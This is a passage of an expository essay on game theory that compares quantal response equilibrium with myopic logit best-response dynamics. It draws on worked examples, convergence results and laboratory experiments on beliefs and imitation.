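Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) found in *The logit-response dynamics* that this selection result depends on its assumptions. The process need not select potential maximisers in games without an exact potential, and the outcome selected can also depend on which players get to revise their strategies.

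In Ann and Bob's game, the outcome depends heavily on whether they revise one at a time or both at once. Exactly one of them insists 79% of the time at λ = 0.4 and 99% at λ = 2 if they revise one at a time, but only 49% and 50% if both revise at once. With simultaneous revision and high precision, each does the opposite of what the other just did, so after both insist, both yield, and then both insist again. As λ grows, the long-run share of each of the four joint actions approaches a quarter, so in the limit the potential maximisers are no more common than the other joint actions.

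Suppose everyone revises at once and the players form two groups, with each player's payoff depending only on the other group's actions, as in any two-player game. Arora, Hassibi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Markov Chain Quantal-Response* that the two groups' actions are then statistically independent in the stationary distribution. With two players, this is because Ann's new action depends only on Bob's old one, and vice versa. Nothing links what they do in the same round, so they coordinate no more often than two people who choose independently.

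Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's general method is to add up the payoffs lost through mistakes. The loss from a move is the payoff that the revising players give up by not making best responses, and the probability of the move shrinks like exp(−λ × loss). For each joint action, one finds the set of moves with the smallest total loss that leads there from every other joint action. Only the joint actions with the lowest total keep a positive share of time as λ goes to infinity. When Ann and Bob revise one at a time, the total is 2 for each outcome where exactly one of them insists, since getting there from the opposite outcome takes a single mistake with a loss of 2. The total is 4 for the outcome where both insist. When they revise at once, the total is 4 for all four joint actions, which is why the joint actions end up with equal shares.

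In repeated laboratory games, everyone usually chooses simultaneously, so exp(λ × Φ) is often the wrong formula for them. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, in *Robust stochastic stability*, show, however, that the process still selects potential maximisers under any revision protocol if the game is symmetric, has two actions, and is supermodular, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more of the others take it. The stag hunt meets these conditions, and at λ = 2 the hunters still hunt hare more than 99% of the time if they revise simultaneously. Ann and Bob's game is not supermodular, because insisting becomes less attractive when the other player insists.

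The process can also fail to select potential maximisers when players revise one at a time, if the game has only a weighted potential, which is a function that records each player's gains after that player's payoffs are rescaled. Suppose that matching on X pays Ann 1 and Bob 7, matching on Y pays each of them 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. If we triple Ann's payoffs, the game has a potential, which is 3 when they match on X and 2 when they match on Y. But the process settles on Y as λ grows. The players leave X more easily because Ann loses only 1 by abandoning it, whereas either player would lose 2 by abandoning Y. Tripling a player's payoffs has the same effect as tripling that player's λ, so the example also shows that the formula for exact potential games requires everyone to have the same precision. Ferraioli lists players with different precisions as an open extension of the model.

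Alós-Ferrer and Netzer prove a weaker result for a wider class of games. They show that the process converges to the set of Nash equilibria in best-response potential games, where a function identifies the best responses but not how much better they are than other actions. The theorem holds if players sometimes revise alone and never have more than one best response. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, look for slight variants of the rule that still select potential maximisers under looser assumptions.

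### How long the long run is

A stationary distribution is a poor prediction if the players would need a million rounds to approach it. When Ann and Bob revise one at a time, they swap roles about once every 13 rounds at λ = 0.4, once every 220 rounds at λ = 2 and once every 88,000 rounds at λ = 5. In all three cases, each of them gets their way half the time under the stationary distribution. But at λ = 5, anyone who watches 100 rounds will almost certainly see the same person give way throughout.

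*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) measures this delay by the mixing time, the number of rounds after which, from any starting point, the process gives every event a probability within 1/4 of its stationary value. The paper proves that for potential games with high λ, the mixing time grows roughly like exp(λζ), where ζ is the height of the highest barrier between any two joint actions. A barrier's height is how far the potential must drop below its starting level on the way from the joint action with lower potential to the other, along the route that makes this drop smallest. For Ann and Bob, ζ = 2, because the potential has to fall from 6 to 4 before it can return to 6.

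For the two hunters, ζ is only 1. At λ = 5, they take about 300 rounds to get from stag to hare, but about a billion to get back. The long-run prediction is quite informative here even though the return to stag is slow, because the process spends so little time at the stag equilibrium.

Auletta and colleagues show that the mixing time has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the precision λ if every player has a dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the others do. With m actions, a revising player takes the dominant one with probability at least 1/m at any precision, so two copies of the game with different starting points cannot stay in different states for long. The limit grows exponentially with the number of players, though, and some games come close to it. In one example, 20 players with two actions each all get 0 if everyone takes the dominant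 action and −1 otherwise. A player's choice then affects payoffs only when the other 19 are all taking the dominant action, and at high λ the mixing time exceeds 260,000 rounds.

Having several equilibria does not always slow convergence either. In their 2010 paper, Auletta and colleagues analysed a game in which three players choose between two sets of shared facilities, and each facility lowers its users' payoffs more as more players use it. Each player's payoff is −2 in one equilibrium and −5 in the other. The mixing time stays below a constant for every λ. In the worse equilibrium, a player who switches alone still gets −5, so a revising player switches half the time, and the others then do better by switching too.

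In larger groups, the delay depends on who interacts with whom. Suppose 20 people each earn 1 for every neighbour they match, and all of them start on the same one of two actions. If they sit in a ring, the first person to switch breaks two matches, and the people next to the switchers can then switch one by one without reducing the total number of matches, so the barrier is 2. If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, the group must pass through an even split, which breaks 10 × 10 = 100 matches. (If payoffs are averages over neighbours instead of sums, the barriers are 1 and about 5.) Auletta and colleagues prove that the process converges much faster on a ring than in a fully connected group, where the mixing time is exponential in the largest difference in potential.

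A theorist can use these bounds to judge when to trust the stationary distribution, but they don't help when the process takes a long time to reach it. For such cases, *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* introduced metastable distributions. A distribution is metastable if a process that starts from it stays within some small distance ε of it for a long time. Ideally, the process also reaches it quickly. If Ann is yielding and Bob is insisting at λ = 5, the chance that this changes in a given round is about 0.00002, so the probability that they are doing anything else stays below 1% for at least 440 rounds. If both start by insisting, they almost always settle on one of the two outcomes in the next round, with equal chances.

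A distribution over joint actions can be metastable even when players keep changing their actions. Suppose 20 players earn a bonus only if they all choose the same one of two actions. Unless the other 19 already agree, a revising player's choice has no effect on payoffs, so the player picks each action with equal probability. At high λ, the group takes roughly half a million rounds to first reach agreement. During that time, each joint action lasts only a round or two, but the distribution over joint actions barely changes. Ferraioli and Ventre proved that metastable distributions exist from every starting point in a wide class of potential games.

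This answers the objection well, but which metastable distribution applies depends on where play began, so at high λ the model no longer gives one prediction for each game. However, this dependence helps the model explain conventions, such as which side of the road people drive on, because they also depend on history.

### Players who notice the pattern

A player who responds only to the last action is predictable. Suppose two people play matching pennies repeatedly, choosing at the same time. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the matcher is myopic with λ = 1, they copy the opponent's last choice with probability 0.88. An opponent who notices this can switch sides every round, winning 88% of the time and earning 0.76 per round on average. The matcher would do better by tossing the coin. Higher precision increases the matcher's losses, and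 at λ = 2 the opponent wins 98% of the time.

A player can exploit a myopic opponent simply by never yielding. If Ann always insists, a myopic Bob with λ = 0.4 yields 69% of the time, so she earns 4.1 per round, compared with 3.1 when both are myopic and revise one at a time. Bob never learns that he could lower her payoff by insisting too.

Defenders of the model can reply that it is meant for large or anonymous populations, where nobody has much to gain from manipulating anyone else. Suppose the myopic player faces 50 opponents and earns the average payoff against them. One opponent who switches sides then changes the player's probabilities by at most about 0.02, instead of 0.76. If partners change every round, someone who misleads a partner in one round cannot profit from it in the next. Economists have worked out the theory for such settings in some detail. Sandholm's (2010) *Orders of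 limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* characterises the stationary distribution in two-strategy games when the population is large and the noise small, for logit choice and several other noisy rules.

However, the reply is in tension with the answer to the previous objection. Having many opponents protects a myopic player, but the process converges most slowly in a fully connected group. Small neighbourhoods speed it up but give each neighbour more influence. The model is easiest to defend when the players have the same interests, as in the stag hunt or the choice of a common standard. Being predictable does no harm there, because the others want to match a player's choice and have no reason to exploit it.

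## What each model requires players to know

Myopic players are easy to exploit because they use so little information. QRE players use more, but how much more depends on where their beliefs come from. The definition requires only that players be right about one another's choice probabilities. Ann might have analyzed the game to work out how often Bob yields, or she might have watched him for a long time. These methods require her to know quite different things, so the table has a column for each.

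| What a player needs | QRE, beliefs deduced | QRE, beliefs learned | Myopic logit best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs | Yes | Yes, or a record of own earnings | Yes, including for actions not taken |
| Others' payoffs | Yes | No | No |
| Others' precision | Yes | No | No |
| What others believe | Yes | No | No |
| Others' choice probabilities | Works them out | Estimates them | No |
| Others' last actions | No | Only as part of the record | Yes |
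| Longer history | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to compute expectations | Yes | Yes, unless own earnings are enough | No |

### Working out what others will do

Suppose Ann and Bob meet for the first time, both with λ = 0.4, and Ann doesn't know how often Bob yields. He would yield 69% of the time if he were certain that she would insist, and 8% of the time if he were certain that she would yield. So whatever he believes, he yields between 8% and 69% of the time.

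Bob can reason in the same way about Ann. If she knows that he does, she can conclude that his belief about her also lies in that range, so he yields with a probability between 0.20 and 0.63. Another step gives 0.23 to 0.54. After ten steps the range is 0.37 to 0.41, and further steps narrow it toward the QRE value of 0.39.

Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, study this kind of reasoning in general. They treat the noise as players' private tastes. They assume that everyone makes an exact best response given their own tastes, that everyone believes everyone does this, that everyone believes everyone believes it, and so on without end. Everyone must also know how tastes are distributed and know that the others know it.

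Every QRE is consistent with these assumptions, but other behaviour often is too. Liu and Maccheroni give two versions of matching pennies as examples. In a symmetric version with a lot of noise, successive steps of reasoning show that each player chooses heads at least 28% of the time, then at least 40%, then at least 45%, with the limit at the QRE value of one half. In a lopsided version with logit noise (λ = 5), one player earns 9 instead of 1 for matching on heads. That game also has a single QRE, but under the same reasoning either player could still choose heads with nearly any probability.

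Ann and Bob have the same problem if they are more precise. At λ = 1, the range stops shrinking at 0.01 to 0.88, the probabilities of yielding in the two lopsided QREs. Ann cannot deduce which QRE she is in, or whether she is in one at all. In games with two players and two actions, the range can shrink to a single QRE only if that QRE is stable under repeated logit response, because an error about one player affects the other's predicted behaviour just as it does under repeated logit response. For Ann and Bob, deduction therefore stops identifying a single QRE at λ = 0.53, where the symmetric QRE becomes unstable.

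For games of this size, Liu and Maccheroni give a condition on the payoffs under which the edges of the range are always QRE probabilities. Coordination games and Ann and Bob's game meet this condition, but games like matching pennies never do. With more players or actions, the condition almost never holds, and Liu and Maccheroni conclude that QRE may in general be too demanding as a prediction. This weakens the case for using QRE to predict behavior in games that people play only once. Even players who reason perfectly and know exactly how noisy the others are may not arrive at the beliefs that QRE assumes, and real players rarely have that knowledge.

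### Learning it from experience

If Ann has seen Bob play often enough, she only has to count how often he yields. She doesn't have to know what he wants, how noisy his choices are or what he thinks of her.

If Bob yields 39% of the time and his choices are independent from round to round, her estimate of that probability will typically be off by about 0.1 after 25 rounds and by 0.05 after 100. Such an error matters more when her precision, λ, is higher. If she overestimates his QRE probability of yielding by 0.1, her own probability of yielding falls only from 0.39 to 0.32 at λ = 0.4, but from 0.30 to 0.08 at λ = 2. Precise players therefore need far more experience before their behaviour resembles a QRE.

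Bob's frequency also has to stay constant while she counts. If he is learning about her at the same time, his early choices don't reliably predict his later ones. This is close to Compte's argument that unstable play limits how precise players can become.

Ann doesn't even need to know her payoff function if she remembers what she earned from each action. When Bob yields 39% of the time, she earns 1.22 on average from yielding and 2.34 from insisting. The logit rule needs only those two averages. But she has to keep trying both actions, because she has no earnings to average for an action she never takes.

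### The last actions, or just their total

A myopic Ann needs to know only Bob's last action and her own payoff function, so she doesn't have to estimate anything. A record of her own earnings is not enough, because she also has to know what she would have earned from the actions she didn't take.

Sometimes a myopic player doesn't need to know what each of the others did. When several firms sell the same product, each firm's profit depends on its own output and the total output of the others, so a myopic firm doesn't need to know who produced what. Similarly, someone choosing between two technologies may only need to know how many neighbours use each.

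However, the rule gives no prediction for the first round, when there is no last action to respond to. The myopic model therefore makes no prediction for a game that people play only once, while QRE at least gives a range of predictions.

### Players who do not know their payoffs

Outside the laboratory, people often see what they earned but not what they would have earned from other actions. One of Marden and Shamma's variants of the logit rule is designed for this case. Every so often, a player tries a random action for one round. The player then compares the payoff from that action with the payoff from the previous one and applies the logit rule to those two numbers.

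For example, suppose Ann and Bob are both insisting and earning nothing. Ann tries yielding and earns 2. At λ = 0.4 she keeps yielding with probability 0.69, the same as if she had known her payoffs. Comparing the two payoffs misleads her if Bob changed his action in the same round, so players have to experiment rarely.

An even simpler rule is "win-continue, lose-reverse". A firm that raised its output keeps raising it if profit went up and starts cutting it if profit went down. The firm needs to know only its own last two outputs and profits. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work showing that firms using this rule reach the outputs that maximise their joint profit if they all adjust at once, but reach the Nash equilibrium if they take turns.

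Friedman and colleagues tested what people do in this situation. Their 72 student subjects played as firms in groups of two or three for 1,200 periods of four seconds each, with new partners after every 400. The price was 120 divided by total output, and each unit cost 10 to produce. The experimenters didn't tell subjects the price formula or the unit cost, only that the payoff function was the same for everyone and never changed. After each period, subjects saw the output and profit of everyone in their group.

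In a group of two, each firm produces 3 in the Nash equilibrium and earns 40. If both produce the minimum of 0.1, each earns 69. If both produce the maximum of 6, the price covers only the cost of production and each earns 10.

Median output in these groups fell from 4.54 over the first 50 periods to 0.28 over the last 400. Neither figure looks like a best response, because the most profitable output is 2.8 against a partner who produces 4.54 and about 1.6 against one who produces 0.28. Groups of three also cut their median output, from 3.46 to 2.08, which is below their Nash level of 2.67.

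Subjects began by copying, and in the first 50 periods those in groups of two closed about 59% of the gap to the higher output in their pair, which was usually more profitable. By the last 50 periods, they moved about a third of the way towards their partner's output, whether it was higher or lower. This response rewarded their partners for cutting output and punished them for raising it. Friedman and colleagues found no tendency towards best response at any stage, and a paid quiz at the end showed that most subjects had never learned even the rough shape of the best-response function.

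This doesn't refute the myopic model, since the model assumes players know the payoff function and these subjects didn't. They also played 400 periods with the same partners, which gave them reasons to cooperate that neither model includes. But the experiment shows that seeing the others' last actions is not enough to work out a best response. People who can't work one out may use the same information to imitate, and imitation led these subjects to very different outcomes.

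### Asking players what they believe

When players do know their payoffs, an experimenter can ask what they expect the others to do. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play this game 60 times in fixed pairs:

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose green 40% of the time. Before each choice, subjects wrote down how likely they thought the opponent was to take each action. They earned up to 10 cents a round for accuracy, under a formula that paid the most on average when they reported their true beliefs.

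Nyarko and Schotter compared these stated beliefs with two kinds calculated from past play. A player with last-action beliefs expects the opponent to repeat their last action, as in the myopic model. A player with long-run-average beliefs expects the opponent to choose each action as often as they have so far, as in the learning route to QRE. Subjects best-responded to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time, but to each calculated kind only about 55% of the time. Random choice would have given 50%.

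The logit rule also fit subjects' actions better with stated beliefs than with beliefs based on past play. With stated beliefs, it assigned the actions subjects took a probability of 0.54 on (geometric) average. Last-action beliefs and long-run averages both gave about 0.504, barely better than a coin toss. The fit to last-action beliefs directly tests myopic logit best response, and the estimated precision was only 0.09. In this game, a best response to the last action was worth 2 or 3 points more than the alternative, so at that precision a subject would choose it only 55% to 57% of the time. Giving recent rounds more weight than older ones hardly improved the fit.

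The stated beliefs also changed by an average of 28 percentage points from one round to the next. Last-action beliefs jump from one extreme to the other whenever the opponent switches, so they would have changed by about 50 points on average if opponents had chosen independently and about evenly each round. Long-run averages change by less than 2 points a round after the first 30 rounds. Subjects seem to have been trying to guess what this opponent would do next, using hunches that neither model includes.

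Subjects would have earned slightly more for accuracy, $4.43 rather than $4.26, if they had reported the long-run averages instead of these hunches. But best responses to their stated beliefs would have earned them slightly more in the game itself.

Nyarko and Schotter also had 28 subjects play with a new partner every round. Their counts imply that these subjects made a best response to their stated beliefs 79% of the time, to long-run averages 67% and to last actions 60%. This supports the argument by Anderson and colleagues that people should pay more attention to averages when partners keep changing. Changing partners made less difference to the stated beliefs, which still moved by 22 points a round although nobody could have been tracking a particular opponent.

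There are two reasons to interpret the 75% cautiously. Subjects may have picked an action first and then reported a belief that justified it, which would make their beliefs look more influential than they were. Also, one player's gain in this game is the other's loss, so the game is a hard test for a model whose players are so predictable.

### Noise in beliefs and noise in actions

In a QRE, players' beliefs are exact and all the noise is in their choice of action. Friedman and Ward (2024), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, tested this by asking players for the same belief several times. In their games, the row player earns X if the players choose Up and Left, 20 if they choose Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. The column player earns 20 in the two cells where the row player earns nothing. They used six versions of the game, with X between 1 and 80.

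The experiment had 164 subjects, who all chose actions in the first stage. In the second stage, 110 of them stated beliefs about the actions already taken in the first and then chose again, five times for each version. They received no feedback until the end, so they had no new information to learn from.

Even so, a subject's highest and lowest stated beliefs for the same game differed by an average of 25 percentage points for row players and 21 for column players. Careless reporting cannot explain all of this variation, because the changes predicted behaviour. When a column player's belief rose by one percentage point, the probability that the player chose the action it favoured rose by 0.4 to 1 points.

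Friedman and Ward then removed one source of noise at a time. To remove noise in beliefs, they replaced each subject's stated beliefs for a game with their median and kept the noisy choice rule. To remove noise in actions, they kept the varying beliefs and assumed exact best responses. For row players, the predictions of each version differed from a subject's observed action frequency by 0.11 on average. For column players, the errors were 0.13 with only noisy actions and 0.16 with only noisy beliefs. Assuming uniform random choice would have given errors of 0.36 for row players and 0.41 for column players. Noise in beliefs was thus about as important as noise in actions, and QRE omits it.

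The difference between averaging payoffs and averaging responses matters here too. A player whose beliefs vary responds to each belief in turn, so how often they choose each action is an average of those responses. The myopic model is one extreme, where every belief is 0 or 1, and QRE is the other, where the belief never changes. The subjects were somewhere between the two.

The results support the part of QRE that describes how people respond to their beliefs. Column players took the better action, given their beliefs, more than half the time, and did so more often as its expected payoff rose. The same held for row players once Friedman and Ward allowed for slight curvature in how those players valued payoffs.

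The assumption that beliefs are correct did worse. Row players' beliefs were about right, but column players expected row players to choose Up overwhelmingly when X was large and Down overwhelmingly when it was small. Row players in the first stage actually chose Up 50% of the time at X = 80 and 31% of the time at X = 1, according to an earlier version of Friedman and Ward's paper. Friedman and Ward suggest that everyone noticed the big prize, but only row players considered how the other side would react to it. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that players can deduce correct beliefs. Because players got no feedback, it leaves open whether experience would have corrected the column players' mistake.

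Asking players to state their beliefs can also change how they play. At X = 5, row players chose Up 40% of the time in the first stage but 61% once they had to state beliefs. A control group that never stated beliefs showed no such shift between stages. Nyarko and Schotter had found little effect in their game, so the effect may depend on how lopsided the payoffs are.

### What the analyst needs to know

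Someone who wants to fit a QRE needs only the payoffs and how often each player took each action. Suppose Ann and Bob each yield 39% of the time, so that yielding is worth 1.22 and insisting 2.34. Rearranging the logit rule gives

λ = ln(0.39 ÷ 0.61) ÷ (1.22 − 2.34) ≈ 0.40.

The order of the rounds doesn't enter the calculation.

Action frequencies can also be evidence against QRE, especially across several related games. At X = 40, any regular QRE has row players choosing Up more than half the time, but Friedman and Ward's subjects did so only 42% of the time. However, frequencies don't show the source of the noise. *Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) proposes a model in which players make exact best responses to noisy beliefs. In these games, it allows exactly the same action frequencies as regular QRE, so only data on beliefs can distinguish the two models.

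Averages can also hide myopic play. If Ann and Bob are myopic with λ = 0.4, each yields 43% of the time in the long run. An analyst who sees only that average can fit a QRE to it perfectly with λ ≈ 0.2, but both the model and the precision will be wrong.

The sequence of play distinguishes the two models. When a myopic Ann revises, she yields 69% of the time if Bob has just insisted and 8% of the time if he has just yielded. In a QRE, she would yield 43% of the time in either case. The sequence also provides a test of the myopic model itself, because each of Ann's two rates gives a separate estimate of λ, and the estimates should agree.

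To use the sequence, the analyst also has to know who could revise in each round and what they had seen. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, a subject's output stayed the same until they clicked on a new one. A subject whose output didn't change for ten periods may have chosen it ten times or may have stopped to think.

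## Where the predictions agree and part

Average frequencies are sometimes enough to tell the two models apart without data on the sequence of play. In some games the models predict exactly the same behaviour at every level of precision λ, but in others they agree only when choices are very noisy.

### Very noisy players

Suppose a player has two actions, and let D be the payoff of the first minus the payoff of the second, which may depend on what the others do. The logit probability of the first action is 1/(1 + exp(−λD)). For small λ, this expands to

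1/2 + λD/4 − λ³D³/48 + …

The expansion has no λ² term. Relabelling the actions reverses the sign of D and turns a probability p into 1 − p, so every term after the 1/2 must change sign with D.

QRE puts the expected value E[D] into this formula, whereas the myopic model averages the formula over the values of D:

QRE: 1/2 + λE[D]/4 − λ³E[D]³/48 + …

Myopic: 1/2 + λE[D]/4 − λ³E[D³]/48 + …

If the others' frequencies are the same in both models, the predictions agree through second order in λ. At third order, the myopic probability minus the QRE probability is

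−λ³(E[D³] − E[D]³)/48.

In a game, the other players' frequencies also differ between the models, but only at order λ³. This changes a player's own response only at order λ⁴, so the formula still gives the leading gap. When λ is small, everyone plays close to 50–50. Against one such opponent, E[D³] − E[D]³ equals 3 × the mean of D × its variance, so the gap is −λ³ × mean × variance/16. The minus sign means that myopic play is closer to 50–50 than QRE.

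For Ann, yielding instead of insisting changes her payoff by −6 if Bob yields and by 2 if he insists. The mean is −2 and the variance is 16, so the gap is about 2λ³, or 0.002 at λ = 0.1. The exact frequencies of yielding at that λ are 0.460 for the myopic model and 0.458 for QRE. An experimenter would need more than 100,000 independent choices to get a standard error as small as this difference. The expansion is no longer useful by λ = 0.4, where it gives a gap of 0.13 but the true gap is 0.04.

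For larger λ, we can tell the direction of the gap in some games from the shape of the logit curve. The curve flattens as D rises above zero, so if the first action is always better but by varying amounts, the average response to the different values of D is lower than the response to their average. A myopic player therefore takes such a dominant action less often than a QRE player with the same λ facing the same opponents.

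With three or more actions, the models already differ at order λ². Suppose one action pays 3 or −1, depending on which of two equally likely actions the opponent takes, and two safe actions always pay 1. All three have the same expected payoff, so a QRE player takes each a third of the time. At λ = 1, a myopic player takes the risky action with probability 0.79 after seeing the opponent action that makes it pay 3 and 0.06 after seeing the other, which averages 0.43. If there were only one safe action, the two probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12, and the average would be one half, as in QRE. So myopic players with several options can appear to like risk, although the model includes no preference for it.

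### Games that cannot separate the models

If D doesn't depend on the others' actions, averaging over those actions leaves it unchanged, so the two models make the same predictions. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always gains a player the same amount g, both models predict that each player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(λg)), independently of the other player and of past play. Even data on the full sequence of play therefore couldn't distinguish the models.

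The two models also make the same predictions in the linear public goods game, one of Anderson and colleagues' examples. Each player keeps some money and contributes the rest to a common pot, and everyone receives a fixed fraction of the pot. Contributing one more unit costs the contributor the same amount whatever the others give, so data from this game can show how noisy people's choices are but cannot distinguish the two models.

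In many prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does, but the two models' predictions may still be close. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Defecting then gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. At λ = 1, the predicted cooperation rates are 23.4% for myopic players and 22.7% for QRE.

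The models agree against every possible mix of opponents' actions only when D is constant, but they can also agree because of symmetry. In ordinary matching pennies, where every win and loss is the same size, both models predict that each player chooses heads half the time at every λ. For the myopic model, Auletta and colleagues (2010) found that all four joint actions are equally common when one random player revises at a time. The sequence of play can still distinguish the models when these averages can't, because a myopic matcher tends to copy the opponent's last choice.

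### A lopsided game of matching pennies

The averages become informative if one of the prizes is larger:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the column player chooses Left with probability y, the row player expects 4y from Top and 1 − y from Bottom, a difference of 5y − 1. If the row player chooses Top with probability x, the column player expects 1 − x from Left and x from Right, a difference of 1 − 2x. In the only Nash equilibrium both differences are zero, so x = 0.5 and y = 0.2.

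At λ = 1, the QRE has x ≈ 0.72 and y ≈ 0.39, as substitution confirms. With y = 0.39, Top is worth 0.95 more than Bottom, so the logit rule gives x ≈ 0.72. With x = 0.72, Left is worth 0.44 less than Right, so the rule gives y ≈ 0.39.

A myopic row player with λ = 1 chooses Top with probability 0.98 after Left and 0.27 after Right. A myopic column player chooses Left with probability 0.27 after Top and 0.73 after Bottom. Their long-run frequencies therefore satisfy

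x = 0.98y + 0.27(1 − y) and y = 0.27x + 0.73(1 − x),

which gives x ≈ 0.59 and y ≈ 0.46. The same calculations for other values of λ give:

| λ | Top, QRE | Left, QRE | Top, myopic | Left, myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

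Both models predict that the large prize draws the row player towards Top, so finding that people respond to their own prizes doesn't favour either one. The column player's behaviour is more useful for distinguishing them. Under QRE, the frequency of Left can fall to 0.2, whereas under myopic play with a common λ it never falls below about 0.456, a minimum it reaches near λ = 1. Even if the two players have different precisions, it stays above 0.41 under myopic play. An experimenter who finds that people choose Left 30% of the time in the long run can therefore reject the myopic model for this game without estimating λ.

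The two models have different limits because a very precise myopic player responds only to which action was better last time, not to how much better it was, so changing the prize from 4 to 400 makes no difference. If both players revise at once, play cycles through (Top, Left), (Top, Right), (Bottom, Right) and (Bottom, Left), and each action is played half the time. In a QRE, the size of the prize always matters, because the column player has to choose Left rarely enough to offset it.

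As in Ann and Bob's game, a QRE can fit myopic averages perfectly, but here only if the two players can have different precisions. If the myopic players both have λ = 1, the QRE that fits their averages has λ ≈ 0.30 for the row player and 0.93 for the column player. No QRE with the same λ for both players fits. The same-λ QRE that matches the frequency of Left has the row player choosing Top 66% of the time. So the test's power comes partly from the assumption that the players are equally precise.

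### Why the protocol does not change two players' frequencies

The two equations for x and y are linear because a myopic player has a fixed response to each action of the other player. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, solve them for any game with two players and two actions. Let s₁ and s₂ be the row player's probabilities of Top after Left and after Right, and let t₁ and t₂ be the column player's probabilities of Left after Top and after Bottom. Then

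x = [s₂ + (s₁ − s₂)t₂] ÷ [1 − (s₁ − s₂)(t₁ − t₂)],

and y = t₁x + t₂(1 − x). At any finite λ the denominator is positive, so there is exactly one solution. The corresponding equations for QRE describe two curves instead of two straight lines, and the curves can cross more than once.

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues assume that both players revise in every round, but the equations also hold for the other protocols:

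- If one player drawn at random revises, the row player keeps the old action half the time and draws a new one half the time. In the long run the old action is Top with probability x, so x = x/2 + [s₁y + s₂(1 − y)]/2, which simplifies to the same equation.
- If the players take turns, the column player's action stays put while the row player responds to it. The row player's new action is therefore Top with probability s₁y + s₂(1 − y), and the column player's next response follows the other equation.

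The argument works for any number of actions, but only for two players. With three players, each responds to a combination of the other two players' actions, and how often each combination occurs depends on the protocol.

In *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) showed how far the result extends in games on networks, where each player plays a two-player potential game with every neighbour and uses the same action in all of them. If the network is bipartite, meaning that the players form two groups and have neighbours only in the other group, the expected number of players taking each action is the same whether one random player revises at a time or all players revise at once. In other networks this number can differ, and they bound the difference using λ and how far the network is from being bipartite.

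Unlike three people in a line, three people who are all neighbours form a network that is not bipartite. Suppose each of these three neighbours earns 2 for every neighbour they match on action A and 1 for every neighbour they match on action B. At λ = 1, they choose A 93% of the time if one person, picked at random, revises at a time, and 96% of the time if they all revise together. In the QRE they choose A 98% of the time. The bound from Auletta and colleagues would allow the two myopic frequencies to differ by a factor of almost 3,000 here, so it holds but is too loose to be of much use for games this small.

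### Who does what at the same time

The protocol can change how often particular pairs of actions occur together even if it leaves each player's frequencies alone. Suppose two players each earn 1 if their actions match and nothing otherwise. With λ = 3, the models predict:

| Model | Frequency of the first action | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, one player revising at a time | 0.50 | 95% |
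| Myopic, both revising at once | 0.50 | 50% |
| QRE, even | 0.50 | 50% |
| QRE, lopsided (two of these) | 0.93 or 0.07 | 87% |

If players revise one at a time, the last to revise was responding to the other's current action and matched it with probability exp(3)/(exp(3) + 1), or about 95%. If both revise at once, their actions are independent in the long run, so the actions match only half the time.

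Auletta and colleagues found the same contrast in a class of coordination games where neither action is safer than the other. They also showed that in a two-player potential game, the long-run chance of a pair of actions under simultaneous revision is the product of each action's long-run frequency when one player revises at a time.

In a QRE of the matching game, the players' probabilities p of the first action are equal and satisfy p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2p − 1))). One solution is always p = 1/2. Near it, the right-hand side changes λ/2 times as fast as p, so two more solutions appear once λ exceeds 2. At λ = 3 these are 0.93 and 0.07. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, Brock and Durlauf find the same kind of threshold for large groups, with several self-consistent averages possible once social influence is strong enough.

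The correlation that Zhuang and colleagues found in this game therefore arises under only one of the two protocols they define. Their measure sums the squared gaps between each joint action's probability and the product of the two players' frequencies. If the players take turns, it is 0.20 at λ = 3 and roughly λ²/16 for small λ, but if both revise at once, it is zero at every λ. Their broader point that the process differs from QRE still holds, because the myopic frequencies generally differ from those of QRE even without correlation.

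The lack of correlation under simultaneous revision also holds only in the long run. At λ = 3, each player copies the other's last action 95% of the time. Two players who match in one round therefore match in the next with probability 0.91, and two who don't match tend to swap actions and mismatch again. Both patterns last 11 rounds on average. A pair that starts with a match will match, on average, in about 64% of its first 20 rounds, compared with 36% for a pair that starts with a mismatch. An experimenter who pools a few short sessions could easily find a correlation that the stationary distribution doesn't have.

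This matters when fitting the stationary distribution to data. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues use the product formula to estimate the preferences of two drivers who meet at a simulated intersection, where each can go or wait. Drivers who avoid each other have correlated actions, which the formula rules out. In one test, the data came from a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, can coordinate the players. With 2,000 observations, the average error in the estimated preference weights was 0.043, compared with 0.017 for a method designed for correlated equilibria. The data suited the second method by construction, so the result doesn't show that real drivers aren't myopic. The estimator also treats the observations as independent, so it ignores the sequence of play.

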